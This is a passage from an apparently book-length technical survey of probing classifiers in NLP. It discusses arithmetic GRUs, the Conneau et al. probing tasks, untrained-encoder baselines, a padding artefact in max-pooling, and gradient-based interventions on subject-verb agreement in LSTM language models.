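The formula for the running total suggests another explanation. In a left-branching expression, $m_i$ is 0 or 1 and depends only on the operator just before the numeral. In a right-branching one, $m_i$ counts every minus sign so far, so the network must track whether the count is odd or even. A single mistake reverses the sign of every following numeral until another mistake corrects it. Right-branching expressions could therefore be harder for a network that keeps a running total, for a reason unrelated to a stack.

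The curves also differed in shape. The correct total stays the same at brackets and operators and jumps at numerals, but the predicted total changed a little at every word. Hupkes and colleagues took this as a sign that the network integrates information more gradually than the algorithm does. Some smoothing is expected from a GRU, because it moves its state part of the way towards a new candidate at each word. The fit was also relatively poor in some of the simplest cases. Veldhoen and colleagues reported high errors for the total on single numerals and for the mode on expressions with two numerals, and acknowledged that the network deviates from the strategy in at least some places.

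### Does the GRU follow the cumulative strategy?

In the journal version, Hupkes and colleagues concluded in one place that the network's strategy "roughly approximates" the cumulative strategy and in another that the two are very similar. The first, more cautious wording is better supported because the experiment compared only two hypotheses.

Comparing the two strategies is a strength of the design. A single high score might be due to a classifier that is good at finding patterns, but the study used the same kind of classifier on the same states for both strategies. Hupkes later recommended comparing hypotheses this way rather than relying on one classifier's accuracy.

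However, a linear model can predict the running total more easily than the recursive result, because a weighted sum can itself add numbers. Suppose the GRU kept each numeral in a separate unit, with its correct sign, and never added them. A classifier with a weight of 1 for each of these units would still predict the running total perfectly. It could not predict the recursive result this way, because the numerals that belong to the current bracket change from word to word while the weights stay fixed. The high correlation thus shows that the state contains the numerals with roughly the right signs, but it is weaker evidence that the network adds them as it reads. The signs are still a substantial finding, since the network has to compute them from the minus signs and brackets.

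Neither paper reports a baseline from an untrained network, so some of the score for the total may come from information about recent numerals that any recurrent network would retain.

Researchers have since asked the same question about large language models. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used a separate linear probe for each word position, layer and variable in multi-step arithmetic problems, training each probe on 10,000 states and testing it on 2,000. It treated high accuracy as a sign that the model had already computed the variable at that point.

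Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, argued that such a probe may be reading the inputs. Merin changed one word or digit of a question at a time and found that every change affected the model's state at the end of the question, even when the changed word was an irrelevant colour. Merin proposes running the same probe on plain codes of the input digits, which contain no computed values, and counting only the accuracy above that level. In the GRU study, a comparable baseline would be a linear model given the numerals read so far without their signs.

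Merin also found that a probe can score low on information that the state contains. An ordinary probe trained on 45,000 questions identified a digit copied from the question at most 52 per cent of the time. A probe that compared ten versions of a question, identical except for that digit, identified it 79 to 96 per cent of the time. The digit's effect on the state was too small for a probe that had to generalise to new questions.

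Another reason the low score for the recursive strategy is inconclusive is that a GRU can store a list of items in a form that linear methods miss. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. They then tried to replace individual symbols in the final state by changing only the part of the state that a linear method had assigned to each position. This worked every time in networks with 1,024 units and never in those with 48. The small networks kept all the symbols in the same units, each at a different scale. Replacing a symbol at its own scale worked 83 per cent of the time in the 48-unit networks.

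A stack of stored results is also a list, and the arithmetic GRU had only 15 units. Its task was different, so it may not have used the onion representation, but if it did, a linear classifier could have missed the stack. The onion was Csordás and colleagues' third hypothesis, and they reached it only after plotting the gate values, so visual inspection helped suggest what to test.

### A refined hypothesis

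In the thesis, Hupkes returned to the arithmetic networks, added 20 LSTMs and tested a third hypothesis. The mode was clearly decodable, but this did not show how the network computes it. The cumulative strategy stores the mode on a stack at every opening bracket. In a left-branching expression all the stored modes are "plus", so most of this storage is unnecessary. The refined strategy uses the stack only for brackets that follow a minus sign. This leaves the stack almost empty on left-branching expressions, which could explain why they are easy.

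If this hypothesis is right, the network must keep track of whether it is inside such a bracket and how many brackets have to close before it is outside again. In (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), for example, two brackets still have to close after the word "2", and one after the word "7". Linear classifiers predicted both properties with high accuracy from nearly all the GRUs and LSTMs. Hupkes concluded that the networks approximate the cumulative strategy with a shortcut, and later described this shortcut as counting the embedded minus signs.

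The refinement explains the good results on left-branching expressions better than the bad ones on right-branching expressions. Even with the smaller stack, a right-branching expression doesn't require retrieving anything from the stack until after the last numeral, so the difficulty would have to come from filling the stack or from keeping count of the minus signs.

Hupkes also examined where the best GRU and the best LSTM store whether they are inside such a bracket. The classifiers gave large weights to several units, which suggested a distributed representation. Hupkes then tested each unit alone by setting all the other weights to zero, and found that a single unit in each network predicted the property almost perfectly. The size of a classifier's weights is therefore a poor guide to where a network stores information. No single value in the GRU's gates was enough to predict the property.

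In the conclusion of the thesis, Hupkes wrote that the method's main limit is that it can only confirm or reject hypotheses the researcher has already thought of. Researchers began to test the separate question of whether the network uses the decoded value by changing the network's states, first in a language model in 2018 and more widely from 2020 on.

Later work on algorithmic hypotheses has compared more candidates and tested each more strictly. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to predict the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. For each of four possible algorithms, they derived how the accuracy of a linear probe for the final order should rise with depth. If the model applies one rearrangement per layer, a probe on layer $l$ should be right for a share $l/T$ of the positions in a sequence of length $T$.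 If it instead combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the pairs and so on, the share should be $2^l/T$, which doubles with every layer.

Li and colleagues also checked whether each algorithm correctly predicted the effect of replacing parts of the model's state. The models consistently learned one of two algorithms. One combines rearrangements in pairs. The other first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out some of the possible orders, and then combines rearrangements in pairs to find the correct order among those left. The researchers found no evidence that any model applied the rearrangements one at a time, the method closest to keeping a running total.

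## Ten probing tasks and the encoders that passed them untrained, 2018 and 2019

The early studies used different tasks, sentences and encoders, so their scores were hard to compare. In May 2018, Conneau and colleagues published ten tasks in a common format and ran them on three types of sentence encoder, each trained in seven ways. They also tested the encoders untrained, with random weights, and one matched or beat its trained versions on several tasks.

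### Ten tasks with one vector as input

The probe receives only a single sentence embedding, whereas Adi and colleagues also gave their probes word vectors. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing. The training set is large enough to train an MLP in case a linear probe cannot extract the property from the embedding. The sentences are 5 to 28 words long and come from novels. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical labels.

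| Task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Sentence length | One of six length classes |
| Word content | Which one of 1,000 mid-frequency words the sentence contains |
| Tree depth | The number of levels in the parse tree, from 5 to 12 |
| Top-level sequence | The series of phrases directly below the sentence node, in 20 classes |
| Swapped neighbours | Whether two adjacent words have changed places, as in "What you are doing out there?" |
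| Tense | Whether the main verb is past or present |
| Subject number | Whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural |
| Object number | The same for the direct object |
| Replaced word | Whether a random noun or verb has taken the place of the original, as in "real or a spoonful" for "real or a ploy" |
| Clause order | Whether two joined clauses have changed places, as in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories" |

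Conneau and colleagues put much of their work into removing cues that would reveal the answer. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so they sampled a set of sentences in which length and depth are unrelated. One sentence, which ends "my past, my fears, and my thoughts were my business", has 22 tokens but a depth of only 5. In the tense and number tasks, no target word occurs in both the training and the test data. In the replaced-word task, the new word forms pairs with its neighbours that are about as common as the original pairs, so an unusual pair doesn't reveal the replacement.

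The new format also lets a linear probe solve the word content task, because each of the 1,000 words is now a class with its own weights. A linear probe could not have solved the version by Adi and colleagues. Logistic regression did better than an MLP on the new version.

### Encoders and upper limits

All the encoders start from the same fixed 300-dimensional word vectors. Two of them are bidirectional LSTMs, whose state $h_t$ at each word joins the forward and backward readings. BiLSTM-last uses the final state as the sentence embedding. BiLSTM-max uses max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each unit $j$ over all the words:

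$$s_j = \max_t h_{t,j}$$

The third encoder is a convolutional network. It computes a vector for each position from a small window of neighbouring words, repeats this through eight layers, and also ends with max-pooling.

The seven training tasks were copying the sentence, translating it from English into French, German or Finnish, writing its parse tree, predicting the next sentence (a form of skip-thought), and judging entailment. For nine of the ten probing tasks, the probe was an MLP with one hidden layer. According to the supplement by Conneau and colleagues, logistic regression scored nearly as well. For the BiLSTM-max encoder trained to translate into French, the MLP beat it by more than three points only on the tasks testing tree depth, word replacement, and clause order.

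Conneau and colleagues also estimated the best score one could reasonably expect on each task, which is 100 per cent for length and word content. For the three tasks with altered sentences, they asked crowd workers to judge 1,000 sentences per task, because some alterations leave an acceptable sentence. In one, for example, a man pulls out a "large round onion" instead of a cork. They kept only workers who judged at least 90 per cent of the control sentences correctly. This left an average of 12 judgments per sentence for swapped adjacent words, but only 2.5 for replaced words and 2.9 for clause order, so the estimates for the last two tasks are rough.

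The results for BiLSTM-max, with the bag-of-vectors average for comparison, were:

| Per cent correct | Constant guess | Upper limit | Bag-of-vectors | Untrained | French | Parse trees | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 100 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 93.3 | 71.7 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 100 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 10.3 | 87.3 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 84.0 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 41.6 |
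| Top-level sequence | 5.0 | 84.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 89.6 | 70.5 |
| Swapped neighbours | 50.0 | 98.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 65.1 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 85.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 86.7 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 88.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 95.1 | 80.7 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 80.3 |
| Replaced word | 50.0 | 81.2 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
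| Clause order | 50.0 | 85.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 66.8 |

Several scores exceed the upper limit, which for the five tasks labelled by the parser is the parser's accuracy. One of the researchers checked 200 labels per task and found 84 to 88 per cent correct. A probe that always gave the true answer would score exactly at the limit, because it would disagree with the wrong labels. The encoder trained to write parse trees scored 95 per cent on both number tasks, well above the limit. Its training trees came from the same parser, and Conneau and colleagues concluded that it had learned to mimic the parser's errors.

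The bag-of-vectors average beats the limit on tense by four points, although it had no training on parse trees. This gap may mean little, because an estimate from 200 sentences has a margin of error of about five points. The probe also learns from 100,000 of the parser's labels and can pick up some of the parser's regular mistakes. The margin of error is too small to explain the 95 per cent on the number tasks.

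### What the words alone give away

An average of word vectors doesn't identify the main verb, so its score of 89.1 per cent on the tense task is surprising. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to the redundancy of ordinary sentences. In 95.2 per cent of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. Word vectors encode tense, so the probe can predict the main verb's tense from their average without identifying the verb. Keeping the test verbs out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because the other verbs in the sentence still indicate the tense.

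The same explanation accounts for most of the result on number. The subject's number matches the sentence's majority number in 75.9 per cent of cases, and the object's does in 78.7 per cent. The average of the word vectors scored 82.1 per cent on subject number and 79.8 on object number, so for subjects it must have used some further clue, possibly verb forms such as "are". The average also reached 68 per cent on the top-level sequence, against 42 for a classifier given only which words occurred. Conneau and colleagues suggested that word vectors also encode parts of speech, which hint at the type of sentence.

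Encoders trained on translation did better on the probing tasks than encoders trained on entailment. BiLSTM-max trained to translate into French led on nine of the ten tasks, all except word content. But the entailment encoder did better on eight of eleven downstream tasks. It classified 79.2 per cent of film reviews correctly, against 76.5 for the French encoder, and 84.5 per cent of sentence pairs in an entailment test, against 79.3. A high probing score therefore does not guarantee a more useful embedding. Conneau and colleagues also said in a conference talk that sentence embeddings "need not be good on probing tasks".

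They then correlated probing and downstream scores across more than 40 embeddings. Word content scores correlated significantly and positively with scores on every downstream task, while sentence length scores correlated negatively with most. They concluded that knowing which words a sentence contains may be enough to do well on the downstream tasks of the time.

This pattern depended on the choice of encoders. A month later, *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (2018) ran the same tests on publicly available models. The encoder that scored highest on word content, with 98.9 per cent, joined several kinds of averages of word vectors. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder scored 54.2 on word content but did better than that encoder on film reviews (80.2 against 78.3) and question types (93.8 against 88.4). Averaged vectors from ELMo, a bidirectional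 LSTM language model, scored highest on sentence length and on five of nine downstream tasks.

### An encoder that had learned nothing

Using vectors from the untrained BiLSTM-max, the probe was 88.8 per cent accurate at identifying which of the 1,000 words a sentence contained. Accuracy was 58.3 per cent after the encoder was trained on English-to-French translation and 17.5 per cent after it was trained on copying. Because copying a sentence requires information about its words, Conneau and colleagues suggested that the encoder trained on copying stores this information in a complex form that the probe cannot easily extract.

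The untrained encoder also beat the entailment encoder on all ten probing tasks. Yet on the eleven downstream tasks, the entailment encoder did better on ten and tied on the other. Training on entailment clearly improved the embeddings, but none of the probing tasks measures that improvement.

A trained encoder's score should be compared with its untrained score as well as with guessing. The French encoder's 89.5 per cent on tense is 39.5 points above guessing, but only 0.3 points above the same network with random weights, so training accounts for at most 0.3 points. Training the French encoder added more on other tasks: ten points on top-level sequence, and seven on both object number and clause order.

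Conneau and colleagues also repeated the probing after every pass through the translation data. The word content score rose with each pass but ended 30 points below the untrained score. Most of the loss must therefore have happened during the first pass, after which the classifier could slowly recover more of the words from the encoder's output.

### Why random weights keep words and positions

A simplified recurrent network shows how this is possible. Leave out the gates and the tanh, so that the update is $h_t = U h_{t-1} + W x_t$. After $n$ words the state is

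$$h_n = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} U^k\, W x_{n-k}$$

The word $k$ places from the end has passed through $U$ exactly $k$ times. If $U$ left every vector unchanged, the state would be a plain sum that didn't depend on word order. With a random $U$, each distance has its own matrix $U^k$, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce different states. Conneau and colleagues described this as a form of positional encoding.

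The words also remain distinguishable. Suppose that $U$ rotates a vector in a random way and shrinks it by a factor $\rho$ slightly below 1. In a space with many dimensions $d$, the terms of the sum are then nearly perpendicular to each other, as random word vectors are in an average. A linear probe can test for a word $x$ at distance $k$ by multiplying the state with $U^k W x$. If word vectors have random directions and equal norms, the ratio of signal to noise is roughly

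$$\rho^k \sqrt{d\,(1-\rho^2)}$$

With 1,024 dimensions and $\rho = 0.9$, the ratio is about 14 for the last word, 5 for the word ten places earlier and 1.7 for the word twenty places earlier. The network retains recent words well and gradually loses older ones.

Max-pooling removes most of this disadvantage because it draws on the state at every word, when that word has just been read. The current word always enters through the same matrix $W$, so it also affects the state in a similar way wherever it appears in the sentence. This would explain why the untrained BiLSTM-max scored 88.8 on word content and the untrained BiLSTM-last only 43.8. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017) counted how many units of the embedding came from each word. In an untrained network the counts were fairly even, with somewhat more from the first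 and last words. After training on entailment, the units came mainly from the few words that carry most of the meaning.

Researchers had used random recurrent networks long before 2018. In reservoir computing, they leave a random network unchanged and train only a simple classifier on its states. One type, the echo state network, dates from 2001. Researchers building one scale the recurrent weight matrix $U$ so that all its eigenvalues have absolute values below 1, which usually makes the influence of old inputs fade. The state then depends only on the input history, and recent words affect it most.

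### The replaced-word score

Random weights don't explain the 73.3 per cent score on the replaced-word task. The replacement can be anywhere in the sentence, so tracking word positions should not help, and the bag-of-vectors average scores close to chance. Conneau and colleagues concluded that some other property of the architecture must be responsible. They could not make sense of the model's errors, which included judging many normal sentences to be altered.

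Later studies did not reproduce the figure. *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* reported 55.8 per cent for InferSent, which is also a bidirectional LSTM with max-pooling, and 59.2 per cent for ELMo. In *A Hierarchical Multi-task Approach for Learning Embeddings from Semantic Tasks*, Sanh, Wolf and Ruder (2018) trained four encoders of this design on tasks such as finding names and linking pronouns to what they refer to, and the encoders scored between 50 and 53 per cent. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested a random LSTM with max-pooling and got 49.7 per cent, which is chance. Even a model with the design of RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, scored 58.4 per cent in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021).

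Wieting and Kiela found a technical fault that may well be the cause. Programs process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros to make them all the same length. If a unit is negative at every word of a sentence, max-pooling over the words gives a negative number, but including the padding gives 0. The sentence's embedding then depends on which other sentences are in the batch. The original version of InferSent had this fault. When Wieting and Kiela changed the order in which sentences were processed, InferSent's score on film reviews fell from 81.6 to 79.9.

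The fault helped because the zeros were correlated with the labels. In the film reviews, padding affected 23 per cent of the sentences, and 91 per cent of those had the same label. Sorting could produce this pattern, because the evaluation program sorts sentences by length, and sentences of equal length may stay grouped by label. When a batch then contains the end of one length group and the start of the next, only the shorter sentences receive padding, and most of them have the label that comes last in their group.

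The potential gain is easy to calculate. Let $f$ be the share of sentences that padding affects and $q$ the share of those that belong to one particular class. A probe can choose that class whenever it detects the zeros and the other class for all the remaining sentences. If the two classes are equally common, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + f\,(2q - 1)$$

For the film reviews this gives 69 per cent, without any information about the content of the review.

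The untrained encoder's answers on the replaced-word task fit this explanation. Of the sentences that people had also judged, the probe labelled 83 per cent as altered, but only 52 per cent were. Its accuracy on them was therefore at most 69 per cent, and it could approach that only if nearly all the sentences it labelled intact were intact. A probe would produce this pattern if it recognised one small group of intact sentences by their zeros and labelled everything else altered.

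The other encoders' scores also fit this explanation. Of the 16 versions with max-pooling, 13 scored between 72 and 74 per cent regardless of training, while all eight versions of BiLSTM-last, which has no pooling, scored between 49 and 56 per cent. The explanation is still an inference, because Wieting and Kiela demonstrated the fault on other tasks and did not attribute the 73 per cent to it.

If the explanation is right, the fault probably raised other scores too. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 55.2 per cent on swapped neighbours and 35.6 on tree depth, where Conneau and colleagues had reported 70.6 and 46.2. On length, tense and number, the two studies' scores differ by no more than three points. On word content, Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 94.1 per cent, higher than the earlier one, but it used different word vectors and had four times as many dimensions. The main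 surprise, that an untrained encoder preserves words better than many trained ones, therefore still held.

### How much the probe has to learn by itself

Zhang and Bowman (September 2018) showed in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* that the size of the probe's training set strongly affects an untrained encoder's score. They compared an untrained LSTM with LSTMs trained on the same kind of text for language modelling, translation, skip-thought or copying. Their probes were MLPs with 1,000 hidden units that read the LSTM's state at a single word.

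The probes predicted the word's part of speech and its supertag. A supertag specifies how a word combines with others. For example, one supertag marks a verb that needs an object on its right and a subject on its left. The data had 45 parts of speech and 1,327 supertags. The baseline was again a lookup table of each word's most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman then repeated the experiment with a tenth and a hundredth of the probe's training sentences:

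| Per cent correct, best layer | Lookup table | Untrained LSTM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all data | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag, all data | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained network was only three points behind the language model at predicting part of speech and beat every copying network. With 1 per cent of the data, it was 20 points behind and did worse than the lookup table.

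Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was recovering the neighbouring words and memorising which combinations of words go with which tags. Memorising them requires many examples, because each combination is rare. To test this, they trained probes to identify which of about 1,000 possible words was a fixed number of places away. The untrained LSTMs did better than all the trained ones.

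This result also supports the trained networks, which preserve less information about neighbouring words than the untrained ones but lead to better tags. Memorised word combinations therefore cannot explain their advantage. When the probe is trained on few examples, it can do well only if the network has already grouped words that behave alike, as the language model evidently had done.

The untrained LSTM also shows that at least part of the difference between layers comes from stacking LSTMs and not from anything the network learned. Zhang and Bowman found that its first layer scored 93.8 per cent on part of speech and its second scored 90.3. Belinkov and colleagues had given a common explanation for the first layer's lead, that lower layers learn about the structure of words. In untrained networks, the first layer was better at identifying a word's immediate neighbours, while the second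 was better at identifying more distant words.

These results suggest that using 100,000 training sentences per task has a drawback, because so much data gives a probe the best chance to make up for an encoder that has learned nothing. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) used 1,200 sentences per class, about 1 per cent of the data, on the grounds that the full sets are usually hundreds of times larger than a statistically sound comparison requires. Others kept the original size, including *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), which trained a linear probe on 100,000 examples for each task.

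### Random encoders as competitors

Wieting and Kiela asked how good a sentence embedding could be without training the encoder. They fed pre-trained word vectors into three encoders with random weights and trained only a logistic regression on the resulting embeddings. The simplest encoder multiplied each word vector by a random matrix, which turned 300 numbers into 4,096, and then pooled the results. The other two were a bidirectional LSTM and an echo state network.

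They chose many dimensions because of Cover's 1965 theorem, which states that points are more likely to be linearly separable after a non-linear mapping into a higher-dimensional space. Using many dimensions also showed that earlier comparisons were unfair, because they had set averages with 300 dimensions against trained encoders with 4,096. When the pooling is a plain average, the random matrix gives a linear classifier no new information, because averaging the projected vectors is the same as projecting the average. Any benefit must then come from the classifier being easier to train. Max-pooling is non-linear, so with it the extra dimensions can give the classifier new information.

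On ten downstream tasks, InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of only 1.7 points. Skip-thought, which had taken about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below the random encoders, though it used older word vectors. Replacing the pre-trained word vectors with random ones lowered scores by 5.4 points on average. By this measure, the word vectors contributed more than training the encoder did.

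The ten probing tasks separated the encoders more clearly. For eight of them, the results were:

| Per cent correct | Average, 300 dim. | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | Skip-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 60.5 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Word content | 87.5 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tree depth | 32.0 | 33.0 | 35.6 | 36.9 | 37.1 | 39.5 |
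| Top-level sequence | 62.7 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| Swapped neighbours | 50.0 | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Tense | 83.7 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Replaced word | 50.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| Clause order | 53.8 | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

The random encoders did about as well as InferSent on word content and tense, which mostly require only detecting certain words. Skip-thought's lead was largest on tasks that depend on word order, such as swapped neighbours and clause order. Wieting and Kiela concluded that training helps with these more intricate properties, but that this hardly improves scores on downstream tasks. They recommended comparing any new encoder with a random projection of the same size, or with a randomly initialised copy of itself.

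### Credit for the training and credit for the architecture

A probe's raw score depends on the word vectors, the encoder's architecture, the encoder's training and what the probe itself learns, so the score alone cannot show that the encoder acquired the information through training. A gain over an untrained encoder with the same word vectors and architecture is much better evidence of learning. This comparison still doesn't isolate what the probe learns, which control tasks with random labels address more directly.

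When the probe has a large training set, a small gain can also hide a large difference between the representations, as in Zhang and Bowman's results for part of speech.

An alternative is to compare two trained networks, one of which had no chance to learn the property. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* trained one RoBERTa-type model on normal text and another on text with the words in each sentence shuffled, then probed the last layer of each. The model trained on normal text did clearly better on swapped neighbours (81.8 against 58.4), clause order (70.9 against 57.0) and top-level sequence (78.3 against 70.9). The two models were level on tense, and the model trained on shuffled text was ahead on tree depth, length, word content and object number.

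The paper contrasted these results with *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019), which had used the same ten tasks to argue that BERT represents surface features in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. If a model trained on scrambled sentences does as well on most of the "semantic" tasks, high scores on those tasks are weak evidence that a model understands sentence meaning.

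Conneau and colleagues had drawn a more positive conclusion from their untrained encoder, arguing that BiLSTM-max "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". They compared this with findings that untrained convolutional networks capture useful properties of images. On this view, the untrained score shows what an architecture makes easy before it has seen any data.

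The argument has some support for recurrent networks. In Wieting and Kiela's results, the random LSTM beat the random projection by nine points on clause order and eight on length. The projection treats every position alike, so this advantage comes from the recurrence, which makes word order and length available to a simple classifier. The benefit applies to sequences in general and is not specific to language.

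In *Neural Language Priors*, Enguehard, Busbridge and colleagues (2019) tested whether architectures with more built-in structure would do better. They gave random weights to convolutional networks, self-attention (the mechanism in transformers) and a tree LSTM, which combines words in the order given by a parse tree. On eight downstream tasks, almost none of them beat the random projection. Wider windows made the convolutional networks worse, and giving the self-attention network the position of each word made little difference. They concluded that a network has to learn before it can benefit from its built-in structure.

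The exception was the tree LSTM on question types, a task that relies heavily on syntax, where it scored 90.3 per cent against 88.5 for the random projection. This small lead may come more from the parser, which had been trained on annotated sentences, than from the random network that used its parse trees.

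## From reading subject number to changing it in a language model, 2018

Comparing an encoder with an untrained copy can show that training made a property easier to decode, but not that the network uses it. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues tested directly whether a language model, a network trained to predict the next word, uses the number of a sentence's subject. They trained probes to predict from the model's states whether the subject was singular or plural. They then used the probes to change those states mid-sentence and checked which verb form the model gave a higher probability. The earlier study of arithmetic networks, by some of the same researchers, had only compared probe scores.

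### The agreement test

An English verb in the present tense has to match its subject in number, meaning singular or plural. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb goes with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A noun like "cabinet", which stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject, is called an attractor. To test a language model, one gives it the words before the verb and compares the probabilities of the two verb forms. The model is right if

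$$P(\text{are} \mid \text{the keys to the cabinet}) > P(\text{is} \mid \text{the keys to the cabinet})$$

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, built a set of 1.35 million such problems from Wikipedia. They chose agreement because it depends on sentence structure. Any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, and a simple rule such as "agree with the most recent noun" fails whenever that noun is an attractor.

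An LSTM with 50 hidden units, trained directly to predict the verb's number, was wrong only 0.83 per cent of the time. But most of the sentences were easy, since a network that received only the common nouns was wrong 4.2 per cent of the time. The full LSTM's error rate rose to about 6 per cent when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and to 17.6 per cent when there were four attractors.

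Language models did much worse. An LSTM of the same size, trained to predict the next word, was wrong 6.78 per cent of the time overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google model with over a billion parameters was wrong on 28.5 per cent of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word isn't enough to learn this kind of grammar.

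Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) came to a more positive conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTMs with two layers of 650 units on Wikipedia text in four languages. A model might choose the right verb in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" just from the association between dogs and barking, so they made the test stricter. For each natural sentence, they made nine nonsense versions by replacing the content words with random words of the same grammatical form. For example, "it presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "it stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". At least three words separated the two words that had to agree.

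| Per cent correct, natural / nonsense | English | Italian | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more frequent form | 65.9 / 42.5 | 54.6 / 54.1 | 67.8 / 63.1 | 60.2 / 54.0 |
| LSTM limited to five words at a time | 70.2 / 58.2 | 81.8 / 78.0 | 90.9 / 77.5 | 91.5 / 85.7 |
| LSTM without this limit | 81.0 / 74.1 | 92.1 / 85.5 | 94.7 / 80.8 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

Italian speakers chose the right form in 94.5 per cent of the natural sentences and 88.4 per cent of the nonsense ones, only two or three points better than the LSTM. On Linzen and colleagues' sentences, the new English model did far better than the Google model and came close to a network trained directly on verb number. Gulordava and colleagues credited the improvement to careful tuning, but did not determine which differences between the models mattered. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a later review,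 treated agreement as the standard example of grammar that depends on structure.

### Where the LSTM keeps the number

The scores on the agreement test don't show how the network carries the subject's number to the verb. To find out, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of ten parts of Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM: the hidden state, the memory cell and the three gates, in both layers. The training data came from 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. Every word in a sentence had the same label, the number of the main verb.

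They then tested the probes separately on sentences where the LSTM preferred the correct verb form and sentences where it preferred the wrong one. Averaged over all the words, the results were:

| Probe accuracy, per cent | Layer 1, LSTM right | Layer 1, LSTM wrong | Layer 2, LSTM right | Layer 2, LSTM wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 74 | 57 | 90 | 62 |
| Memory cell | 76 | 58 | 91 | 65 |
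| Gates | 68–69 | 55–56 | 86–87 | 60–61 |

Like the arithmetic study, this one has no baseline from an untrained network, but the comparison between the two groups of sentences partly makes up for this. The probes did much better on sentences where the network went on to choose the right verb, which suggests that the probes and the network's output depend on related information.

Accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and again at the verb. The second peak is unsurprising, because the network has read the verb by then. Accuracy for the two groups diverged three words after the subject when an attractor appeared there, but not otherwise.

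Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether the network stores the number in the same way throughout, which an average over time doesn't show. They trained a separate probe on the memory cell at each position from the subject to the verb, and tested every probe at every position. If the code stays the same, a probe trained at one word should also work at the others. The probes trained at the subject and at the verb worked poorly elsewhere, while those trained at the five words in between worked about equally well at all five. The network thus seems to use one code around the subject and a more stable one from then until the verb. They called these "surface" and "deep" information.

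For sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the probes' accuracy fell below chance on the two words after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues took this to mean that the state no longer contained the subject's number. But if a probe with two possible answers is wrong more than half the time, its output still depends on information in the state, because reversing its answers would put it above chance. More likely, the state now indicated the attractor's number.

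Accuracy on these sentences was already lower at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that an important part of the problem was how the network first stored the subject's number. Another possibility is that the number of some of these subjects was hard to determine. Linzen and colleagues had found errors on subjects such as "aircraft", which is the same in the singular and the plural.

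### A step against the gradient

If the errors start at the subject, correcting the state at that point should improve the choice of verb. Giulianelli and colleagues stopped the LSTM just after the subject, and applied probes to the hidden state and the memory cell of both layers. Let $L(h, z)$ be a probe's loss for the state $h$ and the correct number $z$. They kept the probe's weights fixed and used the gradient of this loss to change the state instead:

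$$h' = h - \eta\, \nabla_h L(h, z)$$

They chose a step size $\eta$ of 0.5 by trial. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence from the altered state.

For a probe that uses logistic regression, the step has a simple form. Let $z$ be 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and let $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ be the probability the probe gives to plural, where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $(p - z)\,w$, so

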